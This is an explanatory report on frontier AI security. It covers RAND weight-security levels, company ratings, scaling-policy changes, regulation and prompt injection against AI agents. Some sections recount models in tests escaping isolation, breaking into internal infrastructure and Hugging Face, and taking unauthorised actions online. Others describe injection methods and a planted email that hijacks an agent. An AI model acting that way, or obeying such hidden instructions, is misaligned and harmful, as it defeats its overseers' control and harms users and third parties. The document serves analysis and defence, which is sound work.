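Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published policies promising stronger security as their models become more dangerous. The makers of train radios and industrial controllers had made no such promises that outsiders could hold them to. An AI company's policy specifies the protection required at a given level of danger, so when a model reaches that level, outsiders can at least ask whether the protection exists.

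The companies started with weak security. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had found very weak defences against espionage at some of the top laboratories. Gladstone had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. RAND wrote in the same year that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

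### What each level would take

RAND lists the measures a developer would need at each of its five security levels. The top three levels differ most in how they isolate the weights and how far they restrict staff.

| Level | Independent layers of defence | How the developer keeps the weights | Demands on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | In a few restricted places, usable only through software that makes copying hard | Several people approve sensitive access; a programme to catch disloyal insiders |
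| SL4 | 4 | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | No unauthorised devices; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | 8 | On a completely isolated network, except for models in production use | Supervision of everyone with access; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

RAND assumes that a strong attacker will have "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so the number of defensive layers matters. RAND found prices for a single zero-day ranging from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so a criminal group can afford one and a leading state can collect dozens. If an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer, and the layers are independent, the attacker gets through two layers 25 percent of the time and eight layers 0.4 percent of the time. But an attacker who can defeat each layer nine times in ten gets through all eight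 43 percent of the time.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes a frontier model's weights slow to steal because they run to terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. If hardware limited the link to 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, and someone might notice. The slower link could still carry about 600 two-kilobyte answers to users every second.

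RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. Both views could be right about different parts of a company. A machine that only answers questions sends out little data, but researchers who are still improving a model may need to move its weights all day. Some experts also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

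RAND's report identified several urgent measures, including fewer copies of the model weights, fewer people with access to them and stronger software around them. RAND judged that a developer could achieve most of these within about a year by making them a priority. The hardest measures would take longer, possibly five years according to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which is based on a conversation with two of the report's authors. These include separate isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that decrypts the weights for use but never releases the decrypted version.

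### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully met SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the story.

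Retellings of the story differ slightly, but all place both companies below SL4, the lowest level meant to defend against leading states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also gives their security as "at or just below" level three, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account, gives it as level three or slightly below. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) has "at or below" in the text but "below" in the summary.

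Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Anthropic's objection is serious because outsiders cannot see most of the SL3 measures, such as who approves access to the weights. But an assessor without access can miss weaknesses as easily as protections, so the lack of access does not show that the rating is too low.

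Anthropic's own documents are consistent with the rating. According to Faisal, the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May 2025, or for anything stronger. It called sophisticated insiders and states using chains of new zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the higher standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

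Anthropic thus knows about the gap, has published it and runs the models anyway. This is risk acceptance in nearly the strict sense, and it is more open than anything in the Microsoft or Colonial cases. The closest parallel is the FAA's published decision to leave aircraft broadcasts unencrypted. But the FAA was a public authority deciding on behalf of the people at risk, and it paid for radars as a fallback, while a company whose weights have been stolen has nothing comparable.

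Technical difficulty explains part of this record. It is a good reason for falling short of SL5, which RAND thought nobody could reach in 2024, but a weaker one for falling short of SL3, since two and a half years have passed since RAND judged that most of its urgent measures would take about a year. The companies have also grown a great deal in that time, adding staff and data centres that they have to protect, so some of their effort may have gone into keeping security at the same level.

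On 2 December, the same week as the ratings, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened cryptographic systems. Someone who stole the model behind one of these discoveries might be able to repeat the discovery.

### What it would cost to go higher

According to Mehta, Rosen said that stronger security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. RAND made a similar point about SL4, which it said requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

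An AI developer that isolates its research network loses a little time on every experiment for as long as the isolation lasts, whereas a weapon programme, as in the military cases, loses some months once when it waits for a security test. The AI developer's managers would therefore feel schedule pressure after a launch as well as before it. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much slower the research would be, so it is hard to tell whether the slowdown would be prohibitive or just unwelcome.

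The only estimate in dollars is for the top level, SL5. An essay by a co-author of RAND's report, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The essay proposes that the government own them and start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. It also proposes that the government develop the tools for SL5 before deciding whether to use them, so that developers could tighten security quickly if a model turned out to need it. This would avoid most of the slowdown for now, but it would not reverse the theft of a model stolen before the tools were in use.

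The same essay gives two reasons why companies will not reach this level on their own. They bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that do not. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also urges governments to require developers, and the services that run their models, to secure the systems they control.

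AI developers are spending on security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. RAND's SL4 calls for staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies, so this is the right kind of hire, but the hiring does not show what the new staff have been allowed to change.

Better protection of the weights would still leave exposed the methods and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines these secrets. A company cannot lock them in one place, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A rival state that learned the methods would still have to pay for its own training run, whereas it could use copied weights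 at once.

### What happened when a threshold fell due

A company that sets its own security standard can meet it, change it, delay the model or go ahead without meeting it.

| Developer and date | What fell due | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stronger security for Claude Opus 4 | Narrowed the standard, then declared it met |
| xAI, May 2025 | Its own deadline for a final safety policy | Missed it by about three months |
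| OpenAI, July 2025 | Safeguards for a model with "High" biological capability | Declared them sufficient and released the model |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Early warnings for hacking and for weapons of mass destruction | Reported the warnings; its plan called for SL2 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Higher standards for future models | Replaced firm conditions with goals and regular risk reports |
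| OpenAI, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" hacking capability | Paused some work and slowed the release |

Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they are. ASL-3 is for models that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. It defined these insiders broadly, as anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, saying it could not rule out that the model needed that level.

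Some critics read the new definition as excluding hundreds of people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, because those people can reach the machines even if they aren't authorised to see the weights. Others found this reading strange. Either way, the change helps explain the ratings of December 2026. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so a company that leaves out the insiders with the best access is not claiming to meet all of SL3.

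Two arguments support the change. The main danger at ASL-3 was that an amateur or a terrorist group would get help with a weapon, and few such people have a colluding engineer inside an AI company. A standard that the company could honestly meet may also be better than one it would miss without saying so. But the timing counts against the change, because a threshold is supposed to bind a company when meeting it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic moved this one in the week before it applied.

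Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went further and dropped Anthropic's commitment to hold back a model whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it cites RAND's judgement on SL5 as a reason why one company cannot promise the highest protection. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a roadmap and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the first of these, covers security controls as well as the dangers of the models. Outsiders now get more information, but less assurance that Anthropic will hold back a model without adequate safeguards. The August admission about Opus 4 resulted from the new system and might have forced a pause under the old one.

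Anthropic has also applied a stricter standard than it had to. It promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first determining whether each model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic explains in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 that this avoids relying on difficult and subjective judgements about capability. The report includes a section on how the company protects the weights. But writing a report is much cheaper than isolating a network, so this precaution is weak evidence about whether the company would take an expensive one.

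OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and released it with extra safeguards. According to the IFP essay, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks. If so, outsiders could not have shown that OpenAI had missed its standard, because only OpenAI could say what the standard was.

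The framework had a visible effect in August 2026, when OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI also paused some of its work that month for a similar reason. It has since released Astra, but this is still the clearest case on record of a developer's written threshold delaying its work.

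Google DeepMind set itself a lower target. The IFP essay notes that the company planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 stops opportunistic professionals but not criminal syndicates or insiders. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 models had set off early warnings for this kind of risk. RAND's experts thought that many ordinary organisations already had much of what the lower security levels require, so a company of Google's size could probably meet SL2 without slowing its work.

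xAI published a draft policy in February 2025, promised a final one within three months and produced it in August, after releasing its Grok 4 model. The final version asserts that xAI's security would stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That is roughly an SL3 claim, but the company offered no outside assessment to support it.

No developer in these cases held back a model because it was too easy to steal. OpenAI delayed its model because of what it could do. Delaying a release also does not protect the weights, because they exist as soon as training ends. Anthropic told Axios that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work. A spy inside the company's network would have found it at least as valuable as a released model.

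Some later delays might help with security, although the companies gave other reasons for them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has put off its next large training run until at least January 2027 and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research. Two weeks is enough time to test a model but probably not to rebuild the network that holds it.

### What the law requires

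California and the European Union have both made parts of these voluntary policies compulsory, but neither has set a minimum security level like RAND's.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. It must follow that framework and may not make materially false statements about it. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. However, a developer can commit to little in its framework, or change it later if it publishes an explanation.

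SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule, even if it noticed the copying. This is a large omission, since a careful thief would avoid causing harm that investigators could trace.

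European rules come closer to covering the theft itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. A code of practice from July 2025 details what companies that sign it must do. They must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within about five days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Fines under the act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

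The code does not appear to specify how capable an insider the protection must stop, so Anthropic's narrower standard may satisfy it. Whether it does will depend largely on how the AI Office uses its enforcement powers, which are too new to have produced a record.

### Intrusions, leaks and a missing filter

The known intrusions at AI companies mostly reached something less valuable than the weights. In March 2026, documents about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model became public. They described it as the company's most capable model yet and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*). Anthropic blamed a mistake in setting up its publishing system. Within days it also accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which it blamed on human error. Neither leak needed a skilled attacker.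 RAND's first two security levels are largely about getting such basics right everywhere, which is harder for a company that is growing fast.

In April 2026, an outside tip exposed a more serious failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used models that weren't part of their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

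The response worked because the contractors had a key, which Anthropic could cancel, and not the weights.

Anthropic also found, and disclosed in its August risk report, that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been working on the same contractor platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blog's summary of the report, puts the gap at eleven months and says that the company revised an earlier risk rating because of it. Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" while the filters were off. Nobody had knowingly accepted the gap. As with Colonial's old login, the company had no reliable way to check that its intended safeguard was running.

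### Models that attacked from the inside

One unusual incident began in OpenAI's own tests. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

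OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. By OpenAI's account, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to target the company. Broadly, the test lacked isolation that did not depend on software the models could defeat. The test environment still had a path to the research network and from there to the internet.

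Reducing the safeguards was a known risk, defensible only while the isolation held. OpenAI relied on the isolation to make up for the reduced safeguards, as nuclear missile crews relied on the two-person rule when everyone knew the launch code. The models also had unusual skill and, like an insider, started with a foothold in the company's network. For SL3, RAND advises assuming that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, and the same advice seems to apply to a model under test.

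OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and it found three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had no cyber safeguards, again on purpose, and reached the internet because another company had misconfigured the test environment. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The test records existed throughout, so the delay was partly a failure of log review, one of the cheapest basic protections.

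In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so better isolation would not have been the remedy.

Anthropic paused some training and evaluations at the end of August, following OpenAI's pause earlier that month (International Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*). In late September, OpenAI said that its advanced models may also have gone after government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). OpenAI had warned in July that it expected such attacks "to become more commonplace" (quoted in Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*).

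The companies deserve some credit for this record. Anthropic searched its files and published what it found, whereas Microsoft took months to correct a statement it knew was unsupported. But Hugging Face, the victim of the first attack, announced it before OpenAI did, and Anthropic began its search only afterwards. It is hard to say how much OpenAI or Anthropic would have found or published if Hugging Face had not discovered the attack.

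### An outside check on a self-assessment

Most of what the public knows about AI developers' safeguards comes from the developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has checked part of one such account. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about AI systems taking over AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

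Reports and reviews like these go out of date quickly. The February report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither it nor METR's review applied to Mythos Preview, which already existed when METR wrote. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (the danger that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own) from "very low" to "low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online explanation of the August report, notes that the report describes the situation as of 15 July, before Anthropic released Opus 5.

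METR's review assessed an argument about automated research, not the protection of the weights, so it cannot settle the dispute over the RAND ratings. Anthropic could help settle it by letting outside assessors see its internal systems.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that voluntary reports would be useful but changed his mind. In his *Anthropic Risk Report*, he calls some of Anthropic's August disclosures alarming and points out that the company did not have to make them. Companies that publish less may have a better reputation even if their security gaps are worse.

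### What outsiders cannot see

The December ratings cover two companies, and the reviews behind them are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which SL3 measures are missing. A company that lacks one kind of device check and a company that lets hundreds of people copy the weights could both be rated "just below" SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, judges frontier companies as a group to be at roughly SL3, but does not measure each firm.

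Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of a developer's weaknesses would help attackers. RAND's SL4 itself includes keeping sensitive details of the security system confidential. Secrecy becomes more of a problem when the government joins in. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures, and that members of Congress criticised its approach as ad hoc. The measures may be good, but the Pentagon's classified weapon findings are a reason for caution, because secrecy kept designers from learning about flaws that their own colleagues had already found.

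An intruder can copy a model's weights without removing the originals, so a developer may not notice the theft. No theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic has been announced, but this is only modest evidence that none has happened, particularly since Anthropic took three months to notice what its own models were doing in tests.

A company that notices an intrusion can keep it from the public. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, who learned of it from the press in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the weights and nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report the same intrusion today.

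## AI agents released with a known weakness to hidden instructions

An AI agent is a model that can take actions for its user, such as reading web pages, opening files, sending emails and buying things. Since 2025 the leading developers have released agents that are vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness they describe in their own documents. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. When model weights are stolen, the developer loses its own property, but a hijacked agent mainly harms the customer and the people the customer deals with.

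### Why developers cannot simply remove the weakness

Rescorla (2026) gives a harmless example in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. A user asks a model to rate a research paper from 1 to 10, and the paper contains an instruction to give it a 10. The model may then give it a 10 however bad the paper is. Rescorla cites a researcher who in 2025 found hidden requests for favourable reviews in 18 papers on a public website, although it is unclear whether any of the requests worked.

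The model receives the user's request and the paper as a single stream of text. Markers show where one part ends and the next begins, but nothing forces the model to follow them. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. It has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data.

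Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, label outside text as data, or scan it for suspicious content, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and advises system owners who cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job.

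Prompt injection differs from a default password because waiting for a complete fix could mean never releasing an agent that reads outside material. The developer's main decision is how much access to give the agent in the meantime.

### What OpenAI said about its browser

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. The agent can click and type in the user's browser, including on sites where the user has logged in. Simon Willison, the programmer who gave prompt injection its name in 2022, complained that the launch announcement said little about the problem. It mostly referred readers to the system card for an earlier product. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.)

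Within two days, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The protections he listed included systems to detect and block attacks quickly, a logged-out mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

Before Atlas launched, Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already disclosed a similar flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Fortune (2025) reported that after the launch, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a shared document could change the agent's behaviour, and Brave warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable. Brave had a commercial reason to criticise its rivals, but OpenAI said much the same that December. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it wrote that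 prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent "expands the security threat surface".

OpenAI knew about the gap, disclosed it and kept selling the product, which is close to risk acceptance in the strict sense. It was far more open than Microsoft had been about the login flaw that Andrew Harris reported. But the users who bear much of the risk may never read a security post published two months after the launch.

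According to the same post, OpenAI looks for new attacks by training a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeds. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises its attempt several times before choosing a final version. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead.

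OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. Two more months of testing before launch might therefore have reduced the weakness, though no delay would have eliminated it. OpenAI has not published evidence that a deadline or a competitor determined the launch date, so the schedule's role is again an inference.

### How often the attacks succeed

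Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains unusually detailed measurements. The results vary widely with the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards. In the table, a "scenario" is one simulated task, which counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
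|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, fixed set of attacks, 37 scenarios | Up to 15 | 0.1% chance of success after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, attacker trained on the test, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios broken | 2.05% of attempts; 18 broken |
| Coding, stronger version of that attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 broken | 12.80% of attempts; 36 broken |
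| Operating a computer's screen, attacker trained on the test, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 broken | 0.07% of attempts; 2 broken |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 broken | None |

The main safeguard is a probe, software that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a check that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

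The security firm Gray Swan built the first test with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, and also supplied the attackers for the coding and computer tests. When it replaced its coding attacker with a stronger one, the success rate against the same model rose from 9 percent to 57 percent. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

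The browser test was easier than the others, although its result looks the most reassuring. The attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give false confidence. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.7 percent.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can often try again. In late 2025 Gray Swan tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported attack success rates of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that nearly every attack fails on some tasks, while a few attempts are enough on others.

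### A safeguard that weakened another safeguard

Fable 5.1 has a filter to stop people from using it for hacking. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In the first coding test, the older model answered 95 percent of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also succeeded only when the older model answered.

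Anthropic released Opus 4.8 while reporting that it was somewhat less robust than its predecessor to attacks such as prompt injection. The company said its other safeguards made up for this in practice. Anthropic also used Opus 4.8 as the fallback in a newer, more resistant product, which kept the weakness in that product. It says it is working on how the filters interact.

The results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack on its own. The filter did not sort requests at random, so the requests it passed to the older model may have contained the most effective attacks.

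### Whether the models are improving

Resistance to hidden instructions has probably improved a great deal. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on an attack against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat put the success rate by the 200th attempt at 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If Anthropic used the same 14 scenarios in September, the number broken with safeguards fell from 8 to 2 in seven months. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the attackers may have differed.

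A good test result can be misleading. In the same February tests, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in September a stronger attacker succeeded against a newer model in nearly every coding scenario.

In a July post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Five weeks later, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's stronger attacker had succeeded in 91 percent of its attempts against Opus 5, or 18 percent with probes. Cherny's comparison with earlier models could still be correct, but a customer would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model was safe.

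Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but acknowledges that in one respect the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this regression concerns text that users themselves paste in. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions only the improvement.

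Anthropic's budget model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also became much better at ignoring hidden commands, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's decision to test for prompt injection again before releasing Fable 5.2 in November.

Other developers' models did worse than Anthropic's on the Gray Swan benchmark in September. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent against most of the others. Anthropic published this comparison, which favours its own products, but an outside firm ran the tests. Early in 2026 VentureBeat found that OpenAI and Google published less detail than Anthropic about how often attacks succeeded. A shared benchmark should weaken the market for lemons if buyers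 use it, because it lets them compare products without relying on each seller's claims.

### The Model Context Protocol

An agent can do little good or harm without connections to email, files and other software. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections, in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, such as a search of a company's files, to any AI application that supports the protocol. With a standard, connecting 10 applications to 20 tools takes 30 pieces of software, one for each application and tool, instead of as many as 200 separate connectors.

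The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting over a network. This mattered less for the many early servers that ran on the user's own computer, just as it once mattered little that industrial controllers accepted commands from any sender on a cable inside the plant. But developers soon began putting MCP servers on the internet.

A revision in March 2025 added authorisation based on OAuth, a method that lets one application use a person's account in another without receiving the password. A second revision that June made it harder for a malicious server to reuse a login meant for a different server. Both revisions left authorisation optional.

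In July 2025 the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools to anyone who asked. That month another firm, Trend Micro, reported 492 servers that neither authenticated the applications connecting to them nor used encryption. Some of these servers may have offered only public information. The scans may also have missed better-protected servers, because scanners identify a server by its reply, and the reply from a server that requires a login may not identify it. The scans show that unprotected servers were easy to find four months after the MCP standard added authorisation, but not what share of all servers lacked it or how many still do.

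Authorisation would not stop prompt injection, because it only controls who may use a server. A legitimate user's agent can still fetch an email or document containing hidden instructions. Signatures on aircraft position reports would have a similar limit, since a genuine aircraft can still report a wrong position.

The protocol shows early signs of backward compatibility. The June 2025 revision requires applications that connect over the web to state which version they use, and if one does not, the server should assume the March version. The standard also describes how a server can keep an older connection method running for applications that have not changed. These are sensible ways to avoid breaking working products, but they let old software remain in use.

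The problem is still much smaller than the one facing the railways. Developers can update most MCP software over the internet, and a company can require a login on its own server without waiting for others to do the same. It would lose only the applications that cannot log in. Compulsory authorisation becomes more disruptive as the number of such applications grows, so it would probably have been easiest to introduce in early 2025. OpenAI adopted the protocol that March, and Google announced its support in April. In December Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, so a shared body could now tighten the rules.

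### Whether the releases were justified

Defenders and opponents of releasing agents often think of different precedents. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate and most businesses survive. Willison (2025) compares it to SQL injection, and argues that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is not good enough because databases would be unsafe if their protection failed one time in a hundred.

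The scam comparison is fair in one respect, because companies also employ people whom a clever email can fool, and they limit the damage by restricting what any one employee can do alone. But an attacker can send the same message to a very large number of identical agents. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 was 0.1 percent. At that rate, a message that reached a million agents would hijack about 1,000 of them on average. A real campaign could do better or worse than the benchmark, but a low success rate per attempt can still produce many victims.

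Restricting permissions is the strongest defence because it still works after an attack has fooled the model. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot leak a file that way. David C recommends that a model reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion involving Willison. Under this rule, an email assistant could not use its owner's private files or accounts while reading messages from strangers, which would remove much of its appeal. Rescorla observes that each added capability makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous. Restricting permissions also cannot prevent the inflated paper rating, because the user asked the model to give a rating.

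More than 20 experts and officials ranked the priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), placing better permission systems for agents third in importance. Some of the agenda's writers disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services. But the ranking agrees with the NCSC's advice, and it suggests that agents' current permission systems are not good enough.

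User confirmation is a weaker defence. OpenAI's agents are meant to ask before they complete a purchase or send an email, so an attentive user can stop a false resignation letter. But a user who sees dozens of these requests a day may approve them without reading, like the weapon operators who ignored an alarm that was always red. OpenAI also advises users to avoid broad requests, such as asking an agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. This advice is sound, but it discourages the kind of task people might most want an agent to do.

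Developers also argue that they learn from real-world use. OpenAI says it can study real attacks on its products and train its agents against them. However, the improvement it announced in December 2025 followed attacks that its own automated testing had found, and some of those attacks used strategies that had not appeared in outside reports. This example supports more testing before launch at least as well as it supports early release. Real-world use probably does reveal how criminals behave, but OpenAI has not published figures on how much protection this has added.

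The main argument against wide release comes from the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few had protection against them. David C says better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears that companies will repeat the pattern by building language models into most of their software before securing it. This time they may have no complete fix to install afterwards.

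Researchers have shown many times that they can hijack an AI agent, but nobody appears to have published how often criminals do so or how much users lose. Without those figures, and comparable ones for the benefits, outsiders cannot calculate whether releasing these agents has done more good than harm.

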